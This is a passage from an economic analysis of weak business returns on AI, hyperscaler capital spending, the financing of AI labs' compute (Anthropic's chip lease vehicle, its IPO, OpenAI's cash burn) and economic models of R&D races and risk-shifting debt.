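Evidence from whole companies is weaker, partly because few of them use AI heavily. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to score large US companies' annual reports on a scale from 1 (no sign of current use) to 5 (AI embedded throughout the business). By 2025, 11% of the firms scored 5 and another 10% scored 4 (AI used in production). The combined share was 5% in 2022. Technology companies made up two-thirds of the firms scoring 4 or 5.

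Profits followed a "J-curve", falling at first and rising later. Outside technology, firms that were still piloting AI had profit margins 2.7 percentage points lower than firms with no adoption, while those with deep adoption had margins 12.6 points higher. The 12.6-point gap comes from only 19 companies and is implausibly large as an effect of AI, since the average margin in the whole sample was 12%. Successful companies may simply adopt more AI, and Yu and colleagues present their results only as correlations. The early dip was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for trends within each sector, and they found no link between AI adoption and revenue per employee.

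*The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of 809 US financial institutions, estimates that adopting generative AI reduced banks' return on equity by 4.28 percentage points on average, and attributes the fall to the cost of integrating the technology early. US banks typically earn a little over 10% on equity, so AI would have cost them more than a third of their profits. That is such a large effect that other factors probably explain part of it.

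In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026, *Firm Data on AI*). On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. They answered between November 2025 and January 2026, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, before coding agents were as widely used as they are now.

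Newer surveys show more use of AI but little change in its effect on profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), the annual survey that the consulting firm McKinsey published in August 2026, found that 40% of large organisations were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of all respondents credited AI with any effect on operating profit, about the same share as the year before. About 6% credited it with at least 5% of operating profit and called its impact significant. *Execs see AI value, but ROI is still elusive* (Gibson, 2026) reports on a survey by Google Cloud, which sells AI and so has reason to publish flattering findings. More than eight in ten executives saw value in AI, but only a quarter saw a return on investment.

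Yu and colleagues cite a US Census Bureau survey from April 2026 in which only 19.8% of businesses had used AI for any purpose in the previous two weeks. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share was 35.3% in March. But in McKinsey's survey, nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use in at least one part of the business. The Census Bureau's sample includes many small firms, which use AI less.

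### Why businesses keep buying

Customers are spending more on generative AI, but the $200 billion a year they pay is still less than 0.2% of what the world economy produces. Even if buyers gained twice what they paid, the average executive would see no difference in the company's accounts. If heavy users account for most of the spending, nine in ten firms could truthfully report no effect.

Gains also arrive late. At the company in He and colleagues' study, developers' output was about 1.5 times its earlier level three months after they adopted AI, and twice the earlier level after nine months. Large organisations take longer to change. In an IBM survey of 1,667 senior executives, 75% said governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026). PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Enterprise AI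 Payback Curve* (2026) describes large firms increasing their spending even though they expect to need five to six years to recover it.

Other gains never appear as AI profits. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, more than twice the share that saw any effect on operating profit. Staff may use the time they save to do better work or to finish earlier. Nearly a third said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with coding agents, and few accounting systems record avoided purchases.

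Competition can also keep a real gain from AI out of its buyers' profits. If every insurer buys the same claims tool, rivalry will push down the price of insurance until customers receive most of the savings. The insurers then earn little from the tool, but one that gave it up would have higher costs than its rivals.

Fear of falling behind can even lead companies to buy AI before they know what it is for. In December 2025, *CEOs Will Keep Spending On AI Despite Poor Returns* (Mousicos, 2025) reported on a survey by the advisory firm Teneo in which chief executives planned to keep spending despite patchy results. In early 2026 some technology companies treated heavy use as an achievement in itself, a fashion known as "tokenmaxxing". Meta ran an internal competition that rewarded employees for using tokens. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that an engineer paid $500,000 should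 be using $250,000 of tokens (O'Brien, 2026, *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*). That is about 25 times what He and colleagues' company was spending per developer in April 2026. Revenue from this kind of buying is much less secure than revenue from tools that have proved valuable.

### Customers have started to look at the price

By July, the fashion was fading. Bills had risen faster than productivity. Vincent Gusdorf of Moody's, a credit rating agency, told O'Brien that it was "very easy to create something you don't need with AI". About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had limited their use of AI. In November, *Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs* (Cawley, 2026) reported that most businesses were paying significantly more than they had expected, even though the price of a token had fallen.

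Most of these customers have not given up on AI, and most of McKinsey's respondents expected to invest more. But some have moved work to cheaper models. PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026) summarised a Financial Times report that customers' efforts to control costs could slow growth at Anthropic and OpenAI. The Next Web reported that OpenAI later cut the prices of two of its latest models after corporate customers shifted tasks to Chinese models.

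Customers also save money by choosing cheaper models from the same lab. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) breaks down what businesses spent on Anthropic's models in July 2026, using billing data from Ramp, a corporate card provider. Fable 5, the most capable and expensive model, took 8% of the spending, while the older Opus 4.8 took 28%. Fable's share of the work must have been even smaller, since each token cost more. Anthropic's total revenue still kept rising quickly. Business customers at a conference in September said that cheaper releases from both labs, along with open-source models, were helping them get as much or more from AI while keeping costs down, according to The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*.

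A lab can therefore charge a premium only for work that its best model does noticeably better than cheaper models. For routine work, the cheapest adequate model sets the price, whoever makes it. The premium shrinks as cheaper models catch up, so labs have a commercial reason to keep releasing better ones.

Cutting prices can raise a lab's revenue and still reduce its profit. Suppose a lab earns $100 and spends $48 of it on compute, which was Anthropic's ratio in the second quarter. If it cuts prices by 10% and customers use 12 to 18% more tokens, the range that 李 reported, revenue rises to between $101 and $106. But if compute costs rise in step with use, they reach $54 to $57, which leaves the lab with $47 to $50 instead of $52. The lab gains only if it also makes tokens cheaper to produce, or if it would otherwise have lost the customers. Buyers gain from the lower price, and data-centre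 owners may gain from the extra demand for computing power, so a price war among labs could improve returns for both.

### How weak are the returns in late 2026?

There is no good evidence that businesses in general get nothing from AI. At He and colleagues' company, the gain, by modest estimates, would cover the fees several times over if the extra code was worth having. But most companies cannot yet show an effect on profit, and McKinsey found no improvement in this between 2025 and 2026. Some may be close. In November, *'The progress is real'* (Hale, 2026) described a report by the consulting firm Deloitte in which some companies were finally seeing returns but still lacked insight into what worked.

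Weak average returns don't immediately threaten the labs, because a minority of customers can provide most of the revenue. Willison cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had 6,000 customers spending at least $100,000 a year. But the data centres already under construction need far more revenue than today's heavy users provide.

Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to raise productivity at their own firms by 1.4%. The four countries surveyed produce a little over $40 trillion a year, so the same rise across their whole economies would be worth about $600 billion a year. That gives a sense of how much more businesses might be willing to pay for AI. The AI equipment in use by the start of 2027 would need roughly $370 to $590 billion of revenue a year, before operating costs. Consumers and other countries would provide some of that, but AI companies would still have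 to collect a large share of the expected gain from businesses that are already looking for cheaper models. AI would probably have to raise productivity by considerably more than 1.4% to cover the cost of the equipment and leave buyers with a good return.

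## Who pays for the gap, and have they begun to hold back?

Until customers pay enough to cover the cost of the equipment, others have to make up the difference. Most of that money comes from the hyperscalers' profits, from lenders and from people who buy shares in the labs. The arrangement depends on long contracts, because a lab's promise to pay rent for years persuades others to put up cash now. Weak returns can slow the race only if at least one of these groups stops paying or asks for terms that the companies cannot meet.

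### The hyperscalers' own cash

By Fitzgerald's count, the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. Most of the fall came in the last three months. The total for the year to June 2026 was still $151 billion, so free cash flow in the third quarter must have been about $88 billion lower than a year earlier. Quarterly capex rose by about $96 billion over the same period, so growth in operating cash flow covered very little of the increase. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash in the quarter than they took in. Google's shortfall was $9.1 billion, although that included a European Commission fine and the cost of stocking AI chips to sell to other companies.

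The companies raised their spending plans for 2026 anyway.

| Company | Plan in January | Plan in July | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
| Google | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | over $140bn (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $175bn | $170bn |
| Total | over $640bn | $720–745bn | $720–740bn |

They also expect to spend more in 2027. Google told investors its capex would "increase significantly", and Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks the four are likely to reach a trillion dollars between them, unless the industry deliberately slows down. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, admitted it would be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but told investors, "We can fund this plan." He predicted that AWS would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and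 2028. Amazon's earnings still disappointed Wall Street, but it kept its plan.

A company that runs short of cash can draw on savings, borrow, or return less money to its shareholders, and it would probably stop buying back its own shares before it stopped building data centres. Microsoft still has plenty of room to cut what it returns. In July it told investors that its operations brought in $55.4 billion in the previous quarter (Microsoft, 2026). It paid $35.8 billion in cash for property and equipment, which left free cash flow of $19.6 billion, and it returned $10.2 billion to shareholders through dividends and share purchases.

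Free cash flow can also make a company's finances look better than they are. Microsoft's total capex of $41 billion that quarter included $5.6 billion of finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases. A company pays for a lease over many years, so signing one barely affects free cash flow at the time.

### Why Microsoft cut its plan

Microsoft was the only one of the four to reduce its spending plan in October. 金融界 reported in *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026) that some of Microsoft's contracts for computing capacity from outside suppliers had slipped into the first half of 2027. Microsoft expects its capex to grow faster once the delayed capacity arrives.

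Other evidence supports Microsoft's explanation, though a company facing weak demand might give the same one. Revenue at Azure, its cloud business, rose 48% to $33.2 billion in the quarter (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*). It had grown 41% over the year to June. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft was so short of chips in July that it served Copilot, its own AI assistant, before Azure's customers.

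Business Insider also used satellite images to investigate the suppliers' construction delays, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) noted that one supplier, IREN, moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualized AI cloud revenue into 2027. Customers evidently wanted more capacity than Microsoft could get. The cut was also small, at less than 1% of the four companies' planned spending.

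Construction delays slow the race a little, because a lab cannot train a model on chips that have no building to run in. But poor returns don't cause these delays, which end when the builders catch up. The companies then add the postponed spending to what they had already planned for that year.

### How lenders paid for Anthropic's chips

Anthropic had only $6.2 billion of debt of its own when it listed its shares, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*. Far more borrowing takes place in separate companies that own the equipment and buildings Anthropic uses. Epoch AI traced how one such deal raised $34.5 billion for systems built around TPUs, Google's AI chips:

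1. Anthropic agrees to lease more than one gigawatt of TPU systems for five years.
2. A special purpose vehicle, a company created for one transaction, borrows against the lease. This one is called AI XPV Platform. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lenders, alongside Blackstone and several global banks.
3. The vehicle draws the money in about 16 stages as racks of chips arrive, and uses it to buy the racks. It expects to have drawn about $24 billion by summer 2027.
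4. Anthropic pays rent to the vehicle, which uses the rent to pay interest and repay the loans.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks. Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips and profits when more of them go into use, covers part of any remaining loss.

Broadcom's backstop costs it no cash unless Anthropic defaults, and it lets lenders rely on a company with a longer record and more varied income than Anthropic. The vehicle holds the lease, the racks and the debt together, so each party can work out the most it could lose.

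The lenders did not all take the same risk. The vehicle divided its debt into three parts, called tranches.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Repayment in a default | Covered by Broadcom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6bn | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24bn | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5bn | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

Lenders in tranche B charge 2.75 percentage points more than those in A2. On A2's $24 billion, that would be $660 million a year. Epoch treats this amount as the most that Broadcom's backstop could be worth to lenders, because A2 is also repaid before B. But the backstop may be worth more to Anthropic. Tranche B is small, and without the backstop, lenders might have demanded well over 8.5% to lend the whole $34.5 billion, or might have refused.

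After a default, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. If it sells them, the proceeds go to lenders first and Broadcom then makes up what A1 and A2 are still owed, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. The table shows who would lose money if Anthropic defaulted while the vehicle owed the full $34.5 billion. (This is a simplification, since Anthropic's payments should have reduced the debt somewhat before the last racks arrive.)

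| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | B lenders lose | A1 and A2 lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32bn | nothing | $2.5bn | nothing |
| $15bn | $15bn | $4.5bn | nothing |
| Nothing | $29bn | $4.5bn | $1bn |

The resale price depends on how quickly chip rents fall. Suppose the vehicle repays a fifth of each tranche every year and Anthropic defaults after three years, when the vehicle still owes $13.8 billion. If rents had fallen by 30% a year, the racks would have about a quarter of their six-year earnings left and might sell for a quarter of their original price, or $8.6 billion. Broadcom would pay about $3.4 billion, and the B lenders would lose their remaining $1.8 billion. A real sale could bring in less, because the failure of one of the biggest buyers of computing power would itself lower chip prices.

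### The buildings, and Google's guarantee

Developers at five sites set up project companies that borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres for the racks, with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings and lease the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised the lenders that it will cover part of their losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

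The developer TeraWulf raised $3.2 billion for the Lake Mariner site, where Fluidstack has a ten-year lease with options for ten more. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire shares in TeraWulf.

The Lake Mariner loan pays 7.75%, two percentage points more than tranche A2 of the chip loan, although Google's credit is hardly worse than Broadcom's. Much of the difference probably reflects construction risk. Google's promise for each building takes effect only when that building's lease begins, so until then lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the work. The delays at Microsoft's suppliers show why lenders might worry about unfinished buildings.

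### When suppliers invest in their customers

Epoch calls this kind of arrangement vendor-supported financing, in which suppliers use their own credit to help customers buy their products. Telecoms equipment makers lent to their customers during the 1990s boom. Google and Broadcom have mostly left the lending to others and promised to absorb losses instead.

Suppliers also own part of the labs. In the three months to June 2026, Microsoft gained $3.2 billion on its investment in Anthropic. Anthropic has a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners".

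If a lab failed, its supplier could therefore take several losses at once. If Anthropic failed, Google would lose the value of its shares and a large cloud customer just as lenders called on its guarantee. The guarantee isn't counted in Google's capex and doesn't affect its free cash flow unless somebody defaults. Hyperscalers can therefore support more building than their own cash would allow without it showing in the usual measures of financial strain.

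Microsoft's accounts show that a cloud company can come to rely heavily on one lab. At the end of June 2026, its backlog of signed contracts for products and services it had yet to deliver was $678 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Excluding OpenAI, the increase was only 25%. Those growth rates imply that OpenAI accounts for at least $217 billion of the backlog, or about a third. Yet frontier labs as a group provided only a little over a tenth of Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June. Microsoft has begun to diversify, since all of the backlog's growth in the latest quarter came from customers other than frontier labs.

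### Have lenders become more cautious?

Investors arranged much of Anthropic's financing in early 2026, before the company's revenue rose sharply. Epoch concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power at the frontier. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the chip deal as the start of a programme to support more than 20 gigawatts for labs including Anthropic and OpenAI by 2028. At that deal's price, 20 gigawatts of chips would cost somewhat less than $700 billion, and the labs would also need buildings.

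That conclusion depends on suppliers continuing to guarantee the debt. In the first deal, lenders accepted direct exposure to Anthropic for only $4.5 billion of the $34.5 billion. If Broadcom backed the same share of a programme twenty times as large, its guarantees would approach $600 billion. Lenders would eventually have to ask whether Broadcom itself could pay.

By November, borrowing had become more expensive. Ortutay attributes this partly to fears of inflation and partly to the AI sector's need for cash, and reports that lenders worry AI companies have taken on too much debt with no clear path to profit. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, reported that OpenAI is at a particular disadvantage because it has no credit rating from the major agencies. OpenAI still plans to borrow to fund its growth.

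Higher interest rates do little to slow companies growing this fast. An extra percentage point on tranche A2 would cost $240 million a year, while Anthropic now earns about $17 billion a quarter. The increase matters more to developers and smaller cloud companies, which borrow most of what they spend and earn a thinner margin on it. Lenders would slow the labs much more by refusing to lend than by charging higher rates.

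### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic raised $79.4 billion before fees in November by selling about 956 million shares at $83 each. Existing shareholders sold another 24 million shares, which brought the total to the roughly $81 billion that most reports give. Dina, citing the Financial Times, puts the amount raised at more than $100 billion, but that doesn't fit the number of shares in the offering. SpaceX set the previous record in June, when it raised about $75 billion.

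Strong demand let Anthropic sell more shares in its IPO than planned, at a price above its intended range of $70 to $78. The sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), which raised the company's value to about $1.75 trillion. That was still below the $2 trillion investors had earlier expected. Reports of the share price since then conflict. Dina put the company's value at $1.4 trillion on 2 December, less than its value at the offer price. Two days later, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that the shares were 45% above the offer price.

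By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141 billion over its life and still had $131 billion of it. The proceeds of the flotation bring that to roughly $210 billion. Anthropic's operations were also producing cash, with a positive cash flow of $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*.

Public shareholders have little power to make Anthropic spend more slowly. A company owned by the co-founders holds a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. A separate trust, which Anthropic created to protect its public mission, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Other shareholders can sell their shares or decline to buy more when Anthropic next needs money, but that may not be soon, because it has $210 billion in hand.

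### OpenAI's unfinished funding round

In September 2026, OpenAI sought $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Demand fell short, so it cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. By early December it had secured about $11 billion and given investors more time to commit the rest, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). An adviser to wealthy investors told the Financial Times that none of their clients was interested, and described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

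The price may explain part of the reluctance. If sales through cloud partners count in full for both labs, OpenAI and, at its flotation, Anthropic were each valued at about 18 times annualized revenue. But Anthropic was close to breaking even, while OpenAI was losing more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times that their valuations should not be within 20% of each other. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, reported that investors also complained that OpenAI revealed too little about its finances.

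OpenAI's growth then stalled, with annualized revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target. Forlini attributes this at least partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) takes its figures from the same Wall Street Journal report, in which insiders blamed customers for not increasing their spending. OpenAI replied that it was growing rapidly and that the run rate of its business sales had doubled in the third quarter.

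Booked revenue can keep rising for a while after the run rate stops growing. OpenAI booked $10 billion in the third quarter and expects nearly $13 billion in the fourth, a rise of almost 30%. That would be about $52 billion a year, close to the run rate it had already reached in September, so the fourth-quarter increase would mostly reflect growth that took place during the third.

### How much money is OpenAI losing?

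Published figures for OpenAI's losses differ mainly because they measure different things.

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $10.9bn | Adjusted operating loss, third quarter of 2026 |
| $13.5bn | Operating loss including stock-based pay, third quarter of 2026 |
| $45bn | Cash that OpenAI expects to use up in 2026 |
| Over $100bn | Cash reserves at the end of September |
| $130bn | Amount on its balance sheet, according to a source in December |

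The adjusted loss comes from documents that the Wall Street Journal saw, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The $2.6 billion difference between the two quarterly losses is probably stock-based pay. This pay costs existing shareholders, whose stakes shrink when staff receive new shares, but the company spends no cash on it. Stock-based pay probably also explains why reports of the second-quarter loss range from $10.1 billion to $12.3 billion.

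OpenAI's losses are growing more slowly than its revenue. Its adjusted loss was 150% of revenue in the second quarter and 109% in the third. But the company now expects to burn far more cash than it had planned. In February it expected to burn $25 billion in 2026, after burning $8 billion in 2025. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that the forecast had risen 80%, to $45 billion. OpenAI burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, so the new forecast implies an average of nearly $14 billion in each of the other three.

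The company's cash outflow is larger than its adjusted losses because a company often pays for equipment and capacity before the cost appears as an expense. 杨 attributes most of the outflow to contracts for computing power and to hardware development, including a custom AI chip called Jalapeno and a consumer device.

The reports of OpenAI's reserves don't necessarily conflict, since $130 billion is "over $100 billion". The balance sheet total may also include investments that Yang doesn't count as cash, or money from the funding round may have arrived between the reports. Either figure is enough for OpenAI to pay its bills for now, so the difficulty with the $20 billion round is a warning about later rounds rather than an immediate constraint.

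OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, assuming its revenue triples to $105 billion, which is more than twice its run rate in November. If revenue only doubled to $70 billion and costs stayed the same, the company would burn $75 billion. A presentation in July put its total negative free cash flow from 2026 to 2030 at $278 billion. OpenAI cannot cover that from its reserves, so it needs new investors or lenders even if its forecasts are right. It plans to list its shares in 2027, and two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to accept a valuation below $1.25 trillion.

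### Why contracts delay a brake

Companies that lose confidence in AI may still have to pay for it long afterward. At the end of September, Google had future purchase commitments of $924 billion, plus $152 billion of leases that had yet to begin and other obligations. Together these come to more than five times its planned capex for 2026. Not all of this is for AI, and some of it covers energy and stocks of parts, but Google would still owe most of it even if it changed its plan for next year.

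Anthropic has signed even more relative to its size. In its October filing, it reported at least $475 billion of cloud computing commitments, including at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google's parent, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business. The total depends on which leases are included. Adding the $321.4 billion of leases that had not begun by June gives about $796 billion, close to Mowshowitz's count of $800 billion. Kahn gives a total of up to $750 billion. By its flotation in November, the company put the total at $900 billion.

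Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it far less than it has committed to pay others. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them are free to leave. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. That is about 15% of the $70.7 billion it must pay in the year after September 2026, and some of the revenue may arrive after that year ends.

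If customers cut their spending by a third, Anthropic's revenue would fall almost at once, by more than $25 billion a year at October's run rate, but much of its computing bill would stay the same. Anthropic has responded by offering lower token prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum spend. These contracts make its income safer, but they pass some of the risk to customers, who may end up paying for AI they no longer want.

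Weak sales could even leave a lab with more chips for research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion running models for customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. If customers used less, the company would still owe rent on much of the capacity, so training another model on the idle chips would cost little extra. A fall in demand might therefore speed up research for as long as Anthropic could pay the rent.

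If investors lost faith in the labs in January 2027, the labs would sign fewer new contracts that month, but the chips and buildings they ordered in 2026 would keep arriving. Lenders have already committed the money for racks that Anthropic will receive in summer 2027. Total capital spending could easily rise throughout the year. The first signs of a slowdown would be fewer new leases, weaker plans for 2028 and lower rents for chips. In early December, The Information reported that unsold servers and falling rental rates were testing demand for Nvidia's chips, so chip rents deserve more attention than capital spending.

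Contracts delay a cutback in spending but also make it more sudden. A lab's commitments keep the spending going only as long as the lab can pay. Once it cannot, suppliers have to renegotiate, find another tenant or absorb the loss, and a large part of the planned spending could disappear within a few months.

### Who has slowed, and who would lose?

Only private investors in OpenAI have clearly held back. Even they have put in about $11 billion at a valuation of more than $1 trillion, and much of their reluctance is specific to OpenAI. Two months after OpenAI began looking for $30 billion, Anthropic raised almost three times as much. Investors seem to be moving money from one competitor to another more than pulling it out of the race.

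There are some signs of wider doubt. Several technology companies recently abandoned plans to list their shares. On news of OpenAI's stalled revenue on 4 December, shares in CoreWeave fell 12% and Nvidia 8%, though Nvidia was also in a leadership crisis. Lenders are charging more. But the hyperscalers, which provide the most money, have not slowed their spending or asked for better terms, and three of them have spent more than their operations can cover.

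If Anthropic failed, its shareholders would lose first, including those who had just bought $81 billion of shares. The B lenders would come next, and Broadcom and Google would owe money under their guarantees. The cloud companies would be left with capacity they had built or bought for Anthropic. If OpenAI failed, Microsoft and other suppliers would be in the same position. Most of OpenAI's $217 billion in contracts with Microsoft covers services Microsoft has yet to provide, so Microsoft would not lose that amount in cash, but it would have to find other uses for the equipment. Lenders with guarantees are well protected as long as the guarantors stay solvent. Insurers and other institutions that manage ordinary people's savings fund these lenders.

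If Anthropic failed, its computing capacity would still exist. Google could take over the lease at Lake Mariner, and Broadcom could take over the lease on the TPU racks or sell them. The most likely users would be other AI companies, which might get the capacity for less than Anthropic had agreed to pay. One lab's bankruptcy could therefore lower costs for its remaining competitors, provided their own funders had not lost confidence too.

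## What does economic theory predict when spending outruns returns?

Most funders have kept paying, so there is little direct evidence of how AI companies behave when money runs short. Economists have studied similar situations for decades, including patent races, heavily indebted companies and price wars against weaker rivals. Their models help to show when the gap between revenue and spending would slow the AI race and when it would speed it up.

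### Why racing firms spend too much

In a patent race, several firms look for the same invention and the first to find it takes the whole reward. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models such a race between identical firms. Spending more on research makes an early discovery more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Each firm chooses the level of spending that is best for itself, given what it expects the others to spend.

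Total spending is still too high. An extra dollar raises a firm's chance of winning partly by lowering its rivals' chances, which benefits the firm but not the group. Loury also found that too many firms enter, because newcomers keep joining as long as they can expect any profit. As more firms enter, each spends less, but the discovery arrives sooner.

A simplified contest illustrates the waste. Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Two firms will spend $25 billion each. Neither gains by cutting back alone, since a firm that spent only $15 billion would lower its expected profit from $25 billion to $22.5 billion. Yet if each spent $1 billion, they would have the same chances of winning and save a combined $48 billion. Total spending rises to $75 billion with four firms and $90 billion with ten.

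Racing makes the prize arrive sooner, a benefit this contest leaves out. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) includes that benefit and finds that the result depends on what the loser gets. The table converts the paper's two numerical examples, each with two firms, into the expected time until one firm succeeds.

| What the loser receives | Firms compete | Firms cooperate |
|---|---|---|
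| Nothing | 3 years | 5.9 years |
| As much as the winner | 6.9 years | 3.9 years |

If the loser gets nothing, the competing firms finish in about half the time but spend nearly four times as much each year, which cuts the race's value to them by about 12%. If the loser can copy the winner immediately and for free, each firm waits for the other to do the work, and both spend too little. In general, firms overspend when being in the race is worth more to them than having lost it.

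AI has features of both cases. Cheaper models catch up with the best ones and take some of their customers, so second place is worth something. But a lab that expects AI to speed up its own research may think that a small lead will grow. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a model's value depends on how far ahead of its rivals it is, so a company that pauses loses value quickly and small early advantages can lead to dominance. In *Power Couple?* (2026), by contrast, two developers choose how capable to make their models and then compete on price. That competition can reduce what each earns from extra capability, giving them less reason to spend on expansion than a dominant developer would have.

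Kuhle (2026), in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans*, considers what happens if earnings rise exponentially with skill. Each additional point of skill is then worth more than the last, and under many assumptions firms invest as much as they can borrow. In a milder version, skill rises only with the logarithm of spending, and luck also affects the outcome. For plausible-looking values in his formulas, firms earn back an average of $1.11 for each dollar invested, but the median firm earns back only 74 cents. Investing is therefore sensible in advance, even though most firms lose money. Kuhle built the model for people choosing how much education to get and applied it to AI by analogy, so it shows what could happen but gives no estimate for AI.

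In all these models, companies in a race can earn poor average returns even if none of them has made a mistake. The gap between revenue and spending is then a result of the race and need not make anyone race harder. A bad quarter affects the race only if it changes what companies expect the prize to be worth or what they expect rivals to do. Spending would fall if investors decided that AGI was much further away, but it might hardly change if they decided only that chatbots were less profitable than they had hoped.

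### Why owners with large debts prefer gambles

Debt can give owners a reason to take risks at their lenders' expense, which economists call risk-shifting. Jensen and Meckling (1976) explained why nobody would lend $100 million to a business whose owner had put in only $10,000. The owner would want to try something with a huge payoff, however unlikely, because the owner would keep most of the gains and the lenders would bear most of the losses.

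Suppose a company must choose between two projects that cost the same. The safe one pays 90 for certain. The risky one pays 200 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, or 60 on average. A company without debt would choose the safe project. If the company has debt, it pays its lenders first and its owners keep whatever is left.

| Debt | Owners get from safe project | Owners get from risky project, on average | Lenders get from safe project | Lenders get from risky project, on average |
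|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | 54 | 20 | 6 |
| 60 | 30 | 42 | 60 | 18 |
| 100 | 0 | 30 | 90 | 30 |

Owners who owe 20 prefer the safe project, while owners who owe 100 prefer the risky one. In the last row the gamble gains the owners 30 and costs the lenders 60, so together they are 30 worse off. To find the debt, D, at which the owners switch, set their two payoffs equal:

90 − D = 0.3 × (200 − D)

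90 − D = 60 − 0.3D

D = 30 / 0.7, or about 43

Owners start to prefer the gamble well before the company is insolvent. A company that owes 60 could repay its lenders in full from the safe project, but its owners would still prefer the gamble. Once debts exceed 90, the safe project leaves the owners nothing. Economists call a risky bet at that point "gambling for resurrection", because only an unlikely success could save the company.

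Disappointing returns can push a company past the switching point without any new borrowing. Suppose it owes 40. The safe project leaves its owners 50 and the gamble 48, so they choose the safe project. If the safe project's payoff then falls from 90 to 70, it leaves them only 30, so they switch to the gamble. The switching point drops from 43 to about 14.

For a lab, the safe project might be selling steadily better versions of today's products, and the gamble might be putting most of its money into AGI. Weak sales of today's products would then make AGI more attractive to owners with large obligations. In the example, however, the gamble is worth less overall than the safe project. Many people at the labs believe that AGI is worth far more than anything else they could build, so they would make the same bet even if their lab had no debt. A bold strategy is therefore evidence of risk-shifting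 only if indebted labs are bolder than other labs with similar beliefs.

Lenders who expect the company to gamble will value a promise to repay 60 at only 18. To raise 43 from them, the owners would have to promise to repay about 143, even without interest. Jensen and Meckling concluded that lenders who foresee this risk charge for it, so the owners bear the cost of their own incentive to gamble. Lenders lose money when they misjudge the owners' incentives, or when the company's prospects worsen after they have lent.

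### How far compute commitments resemble debt

Compute commitments resemble debt in two ways. The lab owes a fixed amount however much it sells. If it fails, its shareholders lose only their shares, while suppliers and guarantors bear the remaining losses.

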